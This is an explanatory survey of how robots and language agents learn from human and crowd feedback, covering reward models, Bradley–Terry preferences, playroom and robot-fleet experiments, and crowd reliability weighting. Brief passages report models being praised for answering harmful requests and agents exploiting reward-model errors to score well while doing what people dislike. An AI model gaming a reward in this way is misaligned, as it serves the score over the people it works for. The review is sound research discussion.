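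CerealBar also made honest and accurate feedback unusually easy to get. Players earned more when the agent understood them, so they had a reason to train it well. They knew what their own instructions meant, and each action had only one judge, so the software never had to resolve disagreements. The players all lived in mainly English-speaking places, and Suhr and Artzi didn't test what happens when newcomers join later. On a public stream, people may judge other people's commands with nothing to gain from being honest. A robot with many joints also has far more possible movements than the five in CerealBar.

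Artzi's group later rebuilt the game as a platform for other researchers, described in *CB2* (Sharf, Gul and Artzi, 2023). Anyone could play with an agent or another person on its website.

### Learning from what users say next

Feedback can also come from sources other than buttons. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021) reversed the roles in CerealBar, so the system wrote instructions and people followed them. The system learned from how people carried out the instructions and from their answers to questions about whether the instructions made sense.

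In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) used people's ordinary replies as feedback. In their game, a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes, and the person must get the model to select three to five of them. The person might write "select two men" and then "good" or "try again". After each round, the original version of the model read the replies and labelled the model's earlier actions as positive or negative. The researchers then trained the game-playing version on these labels.

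The best version won 31% of its games at first and 82% after six rounds. When the researchers brought back the initial model at the end, it won 33%, so very little of the improvement came from players adapting. The improved model matched the selection a human would have made on only 53% of turns, up from 31%, but it could still win because players had up to 20 turns to correct its mistakes.

Versions trained only on positive signals did best, unlike in CerealBar. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the model had so many possible actions. Ten shapes contain 582 sets of three to five, so ruling out one selection does little to narrow down which is right. But the versions that used negative signals also used different training algorithms, so this was a less direct test than Suhr and Artzi's. Together, the two results suggest that negative feedback is most useful when the agent has few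 alternatives.

Ordinary conversations with chatbots are harder to interpret. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tried simple signs of satisfaction, such as whether the user replied and how long the reply was. The problem is that a user who got what they needed may leave as quickly as one who gave up.

Clear praise is also rare. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify messages from over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.51% asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, and 40.40% were new requests. In Chen and colleagues' game, moving on usually meant that the model had succeeded, but in a chat it may mean that the user has given up.

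Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users sometimes praised a model for answering harmful requests it should have refused. The researchers also used the content of complaints to improve a model's answers. Training on the improved answers helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that part of the problem is how researchers test such improvements. They asked models to revise answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of flaws fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. However, when only the revision based on the complaint fixed the flaw, a language model judge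 preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

This supports the idea that complaints contain useful information, but the exact gains are uncertain because a language model was also used to label whether each problem had been fixed. On real conversations, its labels agreed only weakly with human checks, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

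A complaint can also help with credit assignment, because it may show which part of an answer was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model is to produce each piece of its answer before and after it sees the user's reply:

A = log [π(piece | conversation and reply) / π(piece | conversation)]

Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets "Yes, water is wet", and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the word "water" from 0.6 to 0.06, the value of A for "water" is about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely, while the probability of "yes" can stay the same. A negative button press would have counted against the whole answer.

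Training on 14,000 real conversations raised an eight-billion-parameter model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model improved more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult maths and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

### When the user can't see the result

CerealBar players could see when the agent picked up the wrong card. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when users are polite about failures or don't know about them. Small language models did 30 simulated tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In one set of tests, the judge was a separate model that read simulated users' reactions.

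One version of this judge mistook polite reactions to failures for approval, and three of its five test runs collapsed after the first night of training on them. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true results, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of models that judged their own attempts. By then, the remaining problem was that the judge accepted too few attempts to learn from.

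In a customer-service test, simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done its job. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Real customers might be more suspicious, but interpreting reactions better can't reveal failures that the customers didn't know about.

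### Retraining agents already in use

Some companies now retrain agents much faster than Suhr and Artzi could. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reports retraining it on users' behaviour about every five hours. The company also reports that, in a live comparison, the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. However, users may keep edits that aren't good.

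Research on physical robots has also moved towards learning during use, with policies that take camera images and language instructions. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots that pool their experience to train a shared policy, then use the improved version. The robots in *π*0.6* (2025) learn from whether each attempt succeeded, and experts sometimes step in to correct them.

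*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies this kind of learning to 96 robots. As in CerealBar, the robots learn from evaluative feedback, but it comes from operators who label each outcome and reset the robot's surroundings. The method therefore doesn't test whether ordinary users' feedback would be reliable enough to train on.

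## Learning to predict people's judgements and training on the predictions

The operators of a robot fleet can label every attempt, but reinforcement learning often needs a reward for every step. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes training an agent in a simulated playroom, where each update used 96 stretches of behaviour of 50 steps each. Someone who rated one step per second would take 80 minutes to rate the 4,800 steps in a single update, and training takes many thousands of updates. With a reward model, people judge only a sample of the agent's behaviour, and the model rates the rest.

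The critics that Mahoor and colleagues trained on their stream's feedback were reward models in this sense, although no robot learned from them. When an agent does learn from a reward model, it also learns from the model's mistakes, and it may find behaviour that scores well but that people would hate.

### From choices to scores

Many reward models learn from comparisons, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every clip has a positive strength *w* and that people choose clips in proportion to their strength:

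P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

If A is three times as strong as B, people choose it 75% of the time. A neural network's score U can also be negative, so the strength is set to w = e^U, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^U(A) then gives:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B))))

Suppose a network gives a clean jump a score of 2 and a clumsy jump a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the clean jump is 73%. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice the person made. This loss is 0.31 if they chose the clean jump and 1.31 if they chose the clumsy one. Choosing the clumsy jump changes the scores more because its predicted chance was lower. If 70% of a large crowd prefer the clean jump, the gap between the scores settles at about 0.85.

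The scores also predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If the clumsy jump scores 1 point more than a fall, then the clean jump scores 2 points more than the fall, and the formula predicts that 88% of people would prefer the clean jump. The scores are only relative, so adding 10 to all of them changes none of these predictions. The formula also assumes everyone judges on the same scale, unless the designers add a way to weight different annotators.

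### Working out what viewers objected to

In *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) learned a reward model with only 30 adjustable numbers. Non-experts watched videos, mostly under 15 seconds long, of a simulated robot moving through bedrooms and living rooms where people were watching television, talking or working. They labelled parts of each video good, neutral or bad. The project's website collected labels for 2,500 videos from 122 simulated rooms.

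Viewers didn't say why they disliked part of a route. A robot crossing the room might block the television and also pass behind someone at a desk. The software therefore gave each activity its own cost function, based on the robot's distance and angle from the people and objects involved, and divided the blame for each bad position:

share for activity a = p(a)Ψ(a) / (sum of p × Ψ over all activities in the room)

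Here p(a) is the chance that a complaint concerns activity a, before considering where the robot was, and Ψ(a) is the cost of the robot's position for that activity. If watching and working have equal p(a) and costs of 0.8 and 0.2, the software attributes 80% of the complaint to watching. It then uses these shares to adjust each activity's cost function, recalculates the shares, and repeats.

Jain and colleagues measured how often the model's ranking of two routes disagreed with users' labels. When they trained it on one type of room and tested it on the other, it disagreed 27% of the time in bedrooms and 17% in living rooms. A rule that only kept the robot away from objects disagreed 46% of the time in bedrooms and 42% in living rooms.

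However, a hand-written rule that counted interrupted activities was wrong only 30% and 23% of the time. The standard errors were four to six percentage points, so it is unclear whether the crowd's labels improved on the experts' rules. Jain and colleagues also used the learned costs on a physical PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, to plan a route that didn't block a person's view of a football match.

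### Marking progress in a simulated playroom

PlanIt's viewers judged how a robot moved but didn't tell it what to do. Abramson and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wanted an agent that could carry out open-ended requests in a simulated house. In each five-minute session, one person gave instructions or asked questions. Some could ask for anything, while others got a prompt such as "Ask the other player to hand you something".

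At first, other people carried out the requests, and the agent learned by imitating them. Then the agent took over their role. In some sessions, a second person watched the agent, took control when it was failing, and handed control back after completing the task.

Raters watched recordings from the agent's point of view and marked moments of progress or error. For example, if the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, they were supposed to give positive marks when the agent picked up the duck, entered the bedroom and put the duck on the shelf. Picking up another object or wandering into a different room earned a negative mark.

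Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, over 400 times the number of yeses and noes from the 2017 Twitch stream. Most episodes had only one rater, so the team rarely collected several opinions on the same behaviour.

The sessions varied too much to compare with each other, so the researchers compared moments within a session, using what they call an inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model. A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one.

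U(t) is the model's score for everything the agent has seen and heard up to time t. When there are only positive marks between t₁ and t₂, the loss is:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−(U(t₂) − U(t₁))))]

For negative marks, t₁ and t₂ change places. When there are no marks in between, the loss is C(U(t₂) − U(t₁))², where C is a constant that sets how much these pairs count. Suppose the agent picks up the duck after 10 seconds and drops it after 25, and a rater marks the first event positive and the second negative:

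| Moments compared | Marks in between | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 seconds | One positive | Raises the later score relative to the earlier one |
| 15 and 30 seconds | One negative | Lowers the later score relative to the earlier one |
| 16 and 24 seconds | None | Brings the scores closer together |
| 5 and 30 seconds | One of each | None, because the software ignores this pair |

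The agent's reward at each step is the change in the score:

r(t) = U(t+1) − U(t)

If picking up the duck raises the score from 0.5 to 1.7, the agent gets a reward of 1.2 at that moment, instead of waiting until the duck is on the shelf. This also means the agent gains less from repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck. If each pick-up raises the score by 1 and each drop lowers it by 1, the rewards cancel out. But the score depends on the whole session so far, so it may not return to its previous value after each drop.

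The reward model also had to learn that an action can be right for one instruction and wrong for another, so for about a third of the training episodes, the researchers created a false example by swapping in an instruction or an agent's reply from another session. They also tried a model that predicted the marks directly, but it produced a weaker agent. This may be because that model had to predict exactly when a rater would click, whereas the inter-temporal model only had to give a higher score after a positive mark than before it.

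Practising with live people would have been too slow, so the software recreated recorded sessions. It replayed the person's words and movements while the agent acted freely and earned rewards from the model. The recorded person couldn't respond if the agent asked, for example, which of two balls to put in a box. The agent also kept learning to imitate people throughout this training.

### How well the playroom agent did

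In new live sessions, people gave an average of 3.5 instructions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Its success rate was 89%. Abramson and colleagues report this as 93% of the human rate in one passage and 92% in another. The agent did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone and completed tasks faster.

For a harder test, the researchers took 162 situations from sessions in which people had tried to find requests the agent would fail at. Each agent attempted each situation ten times, and raters judged the attempts. The agent trained with the reward model again did better than the one trained by imitation alone, and it also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. The improvement was larger for following instructions than for answering questions.

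The researchers also trained an agent on six programmed tasks with programmed rewards. It did well on those tasks but poorly on people's requests. This result supports using human judgements for open-ended requests, but the agent had also practised a much narrower range of tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Abramson and colleagues say that a reward model is useful only for behaviour close to what the raters have seen. As the agent improves, its behaviour moves away from those examples, so people need to judge new recordings. The team tested this process on requests to build towers, where people chose details such as the objects and the location.

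The first round used 55,000 episodes with the imitation-trained agent. For the second, the researchers added 66,000 episodes with the improved agent and updated the reward model. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people did on the tower test. But at five minutes per episode, the two rounds took about 10,000 hours of play for one kind of request, plus the time raters spent marking the recordings.

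Marks can also make the agent short-sighted. Abramson and colleagues warn that the agent may avoid a step that raters have often marked as an error, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal. For example, it might need to take down a tower to replace the bottom block, but raters may have learned to mark a falling tower as a mistake.

### Using a crowd only to direct exploration

The playroom agent learned to maximise predicted judgements, so mistakes in those judgements could directly affect its behaviour. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduced Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method that gives wrong answers less influence. HuGE uses a crowd's answers to choose where a robot should practise, but the robot learns which actions to take from its own experience.

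Suppose a simulated robot arm has to open a microwave. The software shows an annotator two situations that the robot has already reached and asks which is closer to the goal. A network learns an estimated distance d from the answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula with −d as the score. The software then picks one of the earlier situations for the robot to return to, with a probability proportional to:

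e^(−αd)

The constant α determines how strongly the crowd's answers affect the choice. Once the robot gets there, it makes random movements that may lead to something new.

The policy learns through hindsight relabelling. If the robot was supposed to open the microwave but only touched the handle, the software records the attempt as an example of how to touch the handle. The robot can then learn to reach any situation it has visited, and this learning doesn't use the crowd's answers.

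This limits the damage from wrong answers. Suppose three situations have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3, with α = 1. The software chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the crowd's answers reverse the true order, the robot still practises from the most useful situation 9% of the time. It learns more slowly, but any route it finds does reach the goal. A robot rewarded for reducing the estimated distance could instead learn to go to the wrong place and stay there.

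Slower learning may still be a serious problem on a physical robot. Torne and colleagues chose tasks that random exploration was unlikely to solve, such as stacking blocks in a particular order. If poor guidance leaves the robot exploring almost at random, it may not find the goal in a reasonable time, even if it could eventually.

In six simulated tasks with computed feedback, HuGE did better than a method that learned a reward from comparisons. When a lot of noise was added to the feedback, HuGE took longer but still succeeded. Asking for feedback more often reduced the practice the robot needed but increased the total number of answers.

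The researchers recruited 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries through their collaborators' acquaintances. The volunteers gave 2,678 answers to train a simulated robot to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in sequence. The robot learned better from these answers than from computed feedback or from 1,670 answers given by four people. But the larger group gave more answers, so the result doesn't show that a greater variety of people helped. Volunteers recruited through acquaintances are also less likely to sabotage the robot than strangers on a public stream.

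Torne and colleagues then trained a physical robot to pick up and place an object. The training started with five demonstrations and used about 130 answers from one person. The paper gives the training time as 20 hours in one place and about 30 in another.

### Crowds guiding physical robots

HuGE needed a way to return the robot and objects to their starting positions after each attempt. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) adapts HuGE for robots that continue from wherever they end up. The adapted system is called GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning).

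Without resets, the situation that looks closest to the goal may be unreachable from the robot's current position. GEAR therefore estimates which situations the robot can reach, based on how often similar journeys appear in its experience, and then uses the crowd's answers to choose among them. Once the robot reaches its goal, it practises returning to the start, so it can keep learning without someone moving it back.

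Workers on Mechanical Turk guided two physical robots, each of which started with about ten demonstrations. A TurtleBot learned to cross a furnished room in eight hours, using 453 answers from 40 people. A robot arm learned to push a bowl across a surface in one hour, using 200 answers from 22 people. Someone had to nudge the bowl out of a corner roughly every half hour.

Balsells and colleagues also compared feedback from experts and non-experts in a simulated navigation task. They collected 752 answers from 29 people, mostly experts in computer science or robotics, and 445 answers from 66 Mechanical Turk workers. They found that using non-experts didn't make the robot perform worse. But they had screened the workers using four questions with known answers and rejected 12 of the original 78, so the result may not apply to an unscreened crowd.

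HuGE and GEAR take goals as target states, such as the position of a robot or a picture of the finished task, rather than as commands in ordinary language. In the kitchen experiment, the annotators read a description of the task, but the robot didn't receive it. To follow a crowd's commands, the software would have to turn a request such as "tidy the table" into the right target state, or the robot would learn to reach the wrong goal. A target state would be of little use for "dance", because a robot could end in the same position whether it danced or did nothing.

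### Success labels for robots that take commands

Vision-language-action models are policies that can follow written instructions using camera images. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained one to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

After each attempt, the system gets a human label for success or failure. The software turns this into a reward of −1 for every step before the last and a large penalty at the end if the attempt failed. A second network learns to predict the total future reward from the camera images and the command. If the robot is likely to succeed, this value V is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. The software then calculates the advantage of the robot's actions over a stretch of N steps:

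A = V(after N steps) − V(now) − N

Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take another 300 steps. After 50 steps, it predicts that 200 remain. The advantage is −200 + 300 − 50 = 50, so the robot has progressed faster than expected. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the network still predicts 300 steps, the advantage is −50. The network learns from many labelled attempts, so it can judge parts of an attempt without people marking individual moments as the playroom raters did.

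During training, the policy's input includes the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns what each kind of behaviour looks like, and the robot can then act with the input set to "positive". When an expert takes over to correct a mistake, the software always labels the correction positive.

On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. However, the training also included demonstrations and expert corrections, so success labels weren't the only human help. The researchers defined success for each test, for example by requiring a robot to fold a shirt and place it on a stack within a time limit. These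 definitions make labels more consistent, but a user might care about something else, such as how neatly the robot folds the sleeves.

### Software that replaces the judge

Other researchers are developing general reward models that can judge recordings of many robots and tasks. Most existing recordings show successful attempts, which makes it hard for a model to learn what failure looks like. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure by pairing recordings with the wrong instructions, as Nair and colleagues had done for their classifier. They also cut recordings short, so that the first half of a successful attempt can serve as an example of partial progress.

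*Dream2Reward* (2026) describes another system, ReWiND, which creates failures by rewinding recordings. *Robometer* (2026) predicts both the progress at each moment and which of two attempts is better, but its comparisons don't require additional preferences from people. Torne and colleagues had used a similar shortcut for HuGE by assuming that later moments in a demonstration are closer to the goal than earlier ones. A demonstration with 100 moments gives almost 5,000 comparisons this way. The assumption fails if the robot has to undo something before it can continue.

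Lee and colleagues tested how well such models could replace human judges, using 2,831 recordings of real robots with progress scores from 1 to 5 that people had checked. They compared 22 vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, and none did well across all tasks. The researchers' own models came first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones. These results date from January 2026, so newer models may match the human-checked scores more closely.

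More accurate reward models also seem to train better robots. Across three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of the robot trained on it. On physical robots, training with Lee and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model gave better results than training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robotics. Rewards from people still worked better than either.

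In another simulated test, Lee and colleagues compared models that predicted success or failure with models that predicted progress. Robots learned much more slowly from the success-or-failure predictions, but they learned quickly when the simulator supplied correct success-or-failure rewards. The slow learning therefore seems to have been mainly due to inaccurate predictions. This is a reason to ask a crowd how much progress a robot has made, rather than whether it succeeded, when the answers will train a reward model. But the simulator supplied the scores in this test, and people may use a five-point scale less consistently.

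Progress is also only part of what people judge. PlanIt's viewers could object to a robot that reached its destination but blocked someone's view of the television. A model trained only to detect whether the robot had reached the right place would probably give that robot the highest score.

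## Combining people who disagree

Reward models usually learn from many people's judgements as if one person had given them all. Cobot, one of the earliest agents to learn from a crowd, distinguished between its trainers. It was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people met to chat. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe how users there trained it between May and October 2000. Cobot had no robot body, but like a robot on a public stream, it could do only one thing at a time in front of people with different tastes.

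### 254 trainers and one chat program

Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, introducing two people to each other, or starting a "roll call", a local word game in which everyone who agreed with a statement joined in. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and the software also treated "hug" as a weak reward and "spank" as a weak punishment. It credited feedback mainly to Cobot's latest action.

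In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 feedback events from 254 users. Each event was one action that a user rewarded or punished, counted once even if the user did so several times. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 gave 20 events or fewer. One person, whom the researchers call User M, gave 594, or 19% of the total.

Isbell and colleagues gave each user a separate policy for three reasons. They wanted Cobot to treat who was in the room as important from the start, instead of having to learn this from the feedback. They also had fewer than 700 events a month to learn from, and a single policy would have needed about 250 extra inputs to record who was present. Finally, they expected a few people to do a large share of the training and didn't want their tastes to decide what Cobot did for everyone.

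When several users were in the room, Cobot chose its action from a mixture of their policies. User M's policy chose a roll call 99% of the time, while the policy of someone with no preferences would choose one 22% of the time, because two of the nine actions were roll calls. If the mixture were a plain average, the chance of a roll call with User M and three such people in the room would be (0.99 + 3 × 0.22) / 4, or about 41%. It would fall to 22% when User M left. If Cobot had learned a single policy from everyone's feedback, User M's 594 events would have kept influencing it after User M left.

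Separate policies protected the other users from User M, but most of them gained little else. Twenty events spread over nine actions is about two per action, and the policy stayed close to random for the vast majority of users. Cobot also didn't apply what it learned from one user to others with similar tastes.

Some of the feedback was probably unrelated to the action it was credited to. Cobot still chatted and answered questions during the experiment, so a reward for a good answer could be credited to an unrelated earlier action. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that users competed to rise in Cobot's list of favourite playmates, which ranked people by how much they interacted with it, so some of the hugs may have been attempts to move up the list.

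### Why reward fell while Cobot learned

Cobot's average reward fell during the experiment, and Isbell and colleagues give two explanations other than a failure to learn. Users got bored with actions they had once enjoyed, so Cobot was learning preferences that kept changing. Satisfied users also stopped giving feedback. User M and another keen trainer, User S, gave less over time, although Cobot had learned policies that matched what they rewarded.

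The total amount of feedback, including both rewards and punishments, also fell. This is some evidence that users weren't growing angrier, because angry users would have replaced their rewards with punishments. But people also stop responding when they no longer care, so the drop could reflect either contentment or boredom.

Isbell and colleagues therefore compared Cobot's behaviour when User M was present with its behaviour overall. With User M in the room, Cobot shifted strongly towards the actions that User M had rewarded. This is good evidence that Cobot learned what User M wanted, but it doesn't show whether the other people in the room enjoyed the result.

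### What a net score hides

Most systems don't keep a policy for each person. A simple way to combine a crowd's verdicts is the net score from the Vermont streams, (yes − no) / (yes + no). Six yeses and four noes give 0.2. Suppose a robot gets this score for making a small hop after the command "jump". If all ten viewers would count a small hop as a jump, but four voted no because they looked away or hit the wrong key, the right answer is yes and the robot deserves full credit. If six viewers count any hop as a jump and four want the robot to leap higher, 0.2 accurately summarizes a divided crowd, and no single answer is right for everyone.

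More votes solve only the first crowd's problem. If each viewer independently has a 60% chance of answering correctly, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 viewers and about 98% of the time with 101. With the second crowd, more votes only give a more precise estimate of the split.

The score also doesn't reflect how many people voted. Votes of 6 to 4 and 60 to 40 both score 0.2. If viewers typed yes or no at random, at least 6 out of 10 would say yes 38% of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 would say yes only about 3% of the time. One simple correction is to add two imaginary yeses and two imaginary noes to every count. A run with a single yes then scores 0.2 instead of 1, which ranks it below a run with seven yeses and three noes, which scores 0.29.

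Asking people again can help separate error from disagreement. Someone who hit the wrong key will probably change their answer when they see the same run again, while someone who wants a higher leap will still say no, and will also say no to other small hops. This requires the software to record who gave each answer and to show some runs to several people.

The distinction isn't perfect, because a viewer who misread the instructions can make the same mistake every time, and a person can want different things at different times. One of Cobot's users sometimes followed it to a quiet room to train it, and seemed to have different preferences there.

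A net score usually counts signals rather than people, so it also gives heavy users more power. Suppose User M rewards roll calls 594 times and nine other people punish them 10 times each. The pooled score is (594 − 90) / 684, or about 0.74. Averaging each person's score instead gives (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8.

Scoring each person separately stops one user from outvoting nine. But it gives someone who pressed a button once as much influence as someone who has been training the agent for months, and Cobot's clearest preferences came from its most dedicated trainers. A possible compromise is to cap the number of signals counted per person. With a cap of 20, the score in this example is (20 − 90) / 110, or about −0.64.

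### Weighting people by reliability

If people disagree because some make errors, the software can do better than counting everyone equally. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) traces one family of methods to Dawid and Skene's 1979 model. That model estimates the right answers and each person's error rate at the same time, without an answer key.

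In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, the software first treats the majority's answers as correct and measures how often each person agrees with them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to people who agreed more often. The new answers change each person's agreement rate, so the software repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

If a person is right with probability p, Bayes' rule gives their answer this weight:

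w = log [p / (1 − p)]

One judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. Five judges who are right 60% of the time have a weight of 0.41 each, or 2.03 together. If the one good judge says yes and the other five say no, the weighted answer is yes, although a majority vote would be no by five to one. But if both answers were equally likely beforehand, yes has only a 54% chance of being right, and a sixth weak judge saying no would change the weighted answer to no.

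A judge who is right half the time has a weight of 0, because their answers contain no information. One who is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so their "yes" counts as mild evidence for "no".

The calculation assumes that people make errors independently, but the same camera angle or delay may mislead everyone watching a stream. If the five weak judges always make the same mistakes, they provide no more information than one judge, so their combined weight should be 0.41 instead of 2.03.

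It also assumes that every question has one true answer, which can do more damage. In the earlier example of a crowd with two ideas of jumping, the four viewers who want a higher leap often disagree with the majority, so the software estimates that they make many errors and reduces their weight. If it estimates that one of them is right less than half the time, it counts that viewer's honest "no" as a "yes". The minority then has less influence than it would in an ordinary vote.

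Six signals per person, the median on the third Vermont stream, are too few to show who is reliable, even where there is one true answer. Someone guessing at random between two answers gets at least five of the six right about 11% of the time, and someone who is right 90% of the time gets four or fewer right about as often.

### Simulated crowds with different skills

Erskine and colleagues built reliability weighting into an agent that learns by trial and error. They started from Advise, a 2013 algorithm in which a trainer tells the agent whether an action was right or wrong. C is the chance that the trainer's answer is correct, and Δ is the number of "right" answers for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The feedback gives the action a factor of:

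C^Δ × (1 − C)^(−Δ) = [C / (1 − C)]^Δ

This is the log-odds weight in another form. If C is 0.8 and an action has two more "right" answers than "wrong" ones, its factor is 4², or 16, compared with 1 for an action without feedback. The agent multiplies each action's factor by the action's probability under its own policy, which it has learned from the task's ordinary reward.

Advise assumes a single trainer whose reliability the designers already know. Erskine and colleagues' agent instead learns from several trainers and estimates a separate C for each as it learns. It keeps a range of plausible values for each C, which suits trainers who have given little feedback. It also asks about the actions it is least sure of.

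The researchers tested the estimates in a small version of Pac-Man. An agent that always assumed 80% reliability did badly when the true reliability was different, while an agent that estimated reliability did well across the whole range from 80% to 20%. When the true reliability was 80%, the agent that assumed 80% did best.

In the main tests, the agent had four simulated trainers, who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. One task was to control the blood sugar of virtual patients with diabetes. The adult patient's blood sugar stayed in the target range 60.6% of the time without feedback, 80.4% with feedback on randomly chosen actions, and 88.6% when the agent chose what to ask about. Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. In a taxi game, choosing what to ask about made almost no difference. Erskine and colleagues suggest that the choice matters most in tasks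 with few routes to success.

The task's own reward gave these agents some evidence about which actions were good, and so about which trainers to trust. Many crowd-trained robots lack that evidence, for example when a crowd asks a robot to dance. The simulated trainers also differed only in how often they departed from one expert's policy, so the tests cover trainers who make errors but not trainers who disagree about what the agent should do.

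Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, estimated reliability from the way people's answers vary together. Each simulated person chose the better of two clips of a robot. Suppose the software records the first clip as +1 and the second as −1, and each is the better one half the time. If two people are right with probabilities p and q and make independent errors, the covariance of their answers is:

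(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The covariance between two people's answers is 0.64 if both are right 90% of the time, but only 0.04 if both are right 60% of the time. Reliable people stand out because their answers agree more with other people's. The method, called the Spectral Meta-Learner, puts the covariances for every pair of people in a table and takes each person's weight from the table's leading eigenvector, a list of numbers that captures its main pattern.

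In theory, these weights are proportional to 2p − 1, which approximates the log-odds. The approximation can change the result in a close case. The judge who is right 90% of the time now has a weight of 0.8, while the five who are right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 1.0, so the five win.

Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, most of whom were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. The weighted answers were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when people's reliability varied more.

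The researchers then trained simulated robots to walk or run using the answers of two crowds. They had picked the first crowd because weighting its answers was about four points more accurate than a majority vote, and the robots did better with weighting. The benefit was smaller with the second crowd, for which the two methods were about equally accurate. These results are preliminary because the researchers ran each test only ten times and left out the two best and two worst runs. The method also needs every person to answer every question, which the viewers of a public stream won't do.

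### Finding a minority with another goal

Unlike Erskine and colleagues, Chhan and colleagues also simulated a crowd with conflicting goals. Eleven of the fifteen people wanted a one-legged robot to move forwards quickly, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the weights separated the two groups, with the boundary near zero. Using those weights to produce one answer for everybody would have counted many of the minority's votes in reverse. A designer could instead use the weights as a sign that the crowd has more than one goal.

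After more training, the weights no longer separated the groups. The attempts in which the robot moved fastest were now mostly the ones in which it jumped highest, so both groups preferred the same clips. The method can therefore detect a disagreement only if some clips suit one group's goal better and others suit the other's, and people who seem to agree may not have seen such clips.

In a larger simulation with 110 people in the majority and 40 in the minority, the software sorted people into two groups using only their weights, then combined the answers within each group. The minority's combined answers were wrong about 1% of the time, and the majority's were never wrong. A designer could use these answers to train one reward model per group, although Chhan and colleagues do not settle how a robot should balance the two.

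Chhan and colleagues also describe methods by other researchers that keep different preferences apart. Some learn a range of possible reward functions instead of one, while others try to do as well as possible for the person the policy serves worst. They report that one of these methods used 7,500 comparisons per user. By comparison, Cobot's most active trainer gave feedback 594 times in five months.

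Studies with real crowds have so far used simpler methods. Torne and colleagues pooled their volunteers' answers. Balsells and colleagues screened their paid workers, a crude form of reliability weighting that gave workers who failed a weight of 0 and everyone else a weight of 1.

### Ranking robots with a crowd of researchers

People's judgements can also be combined to compare policies that have already been trained. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which evaluators at seven universities used the same kind of robot arm but chose their own tasks. An evaluator arranged objects, wrote a command, and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the one they preferred, and explained why.

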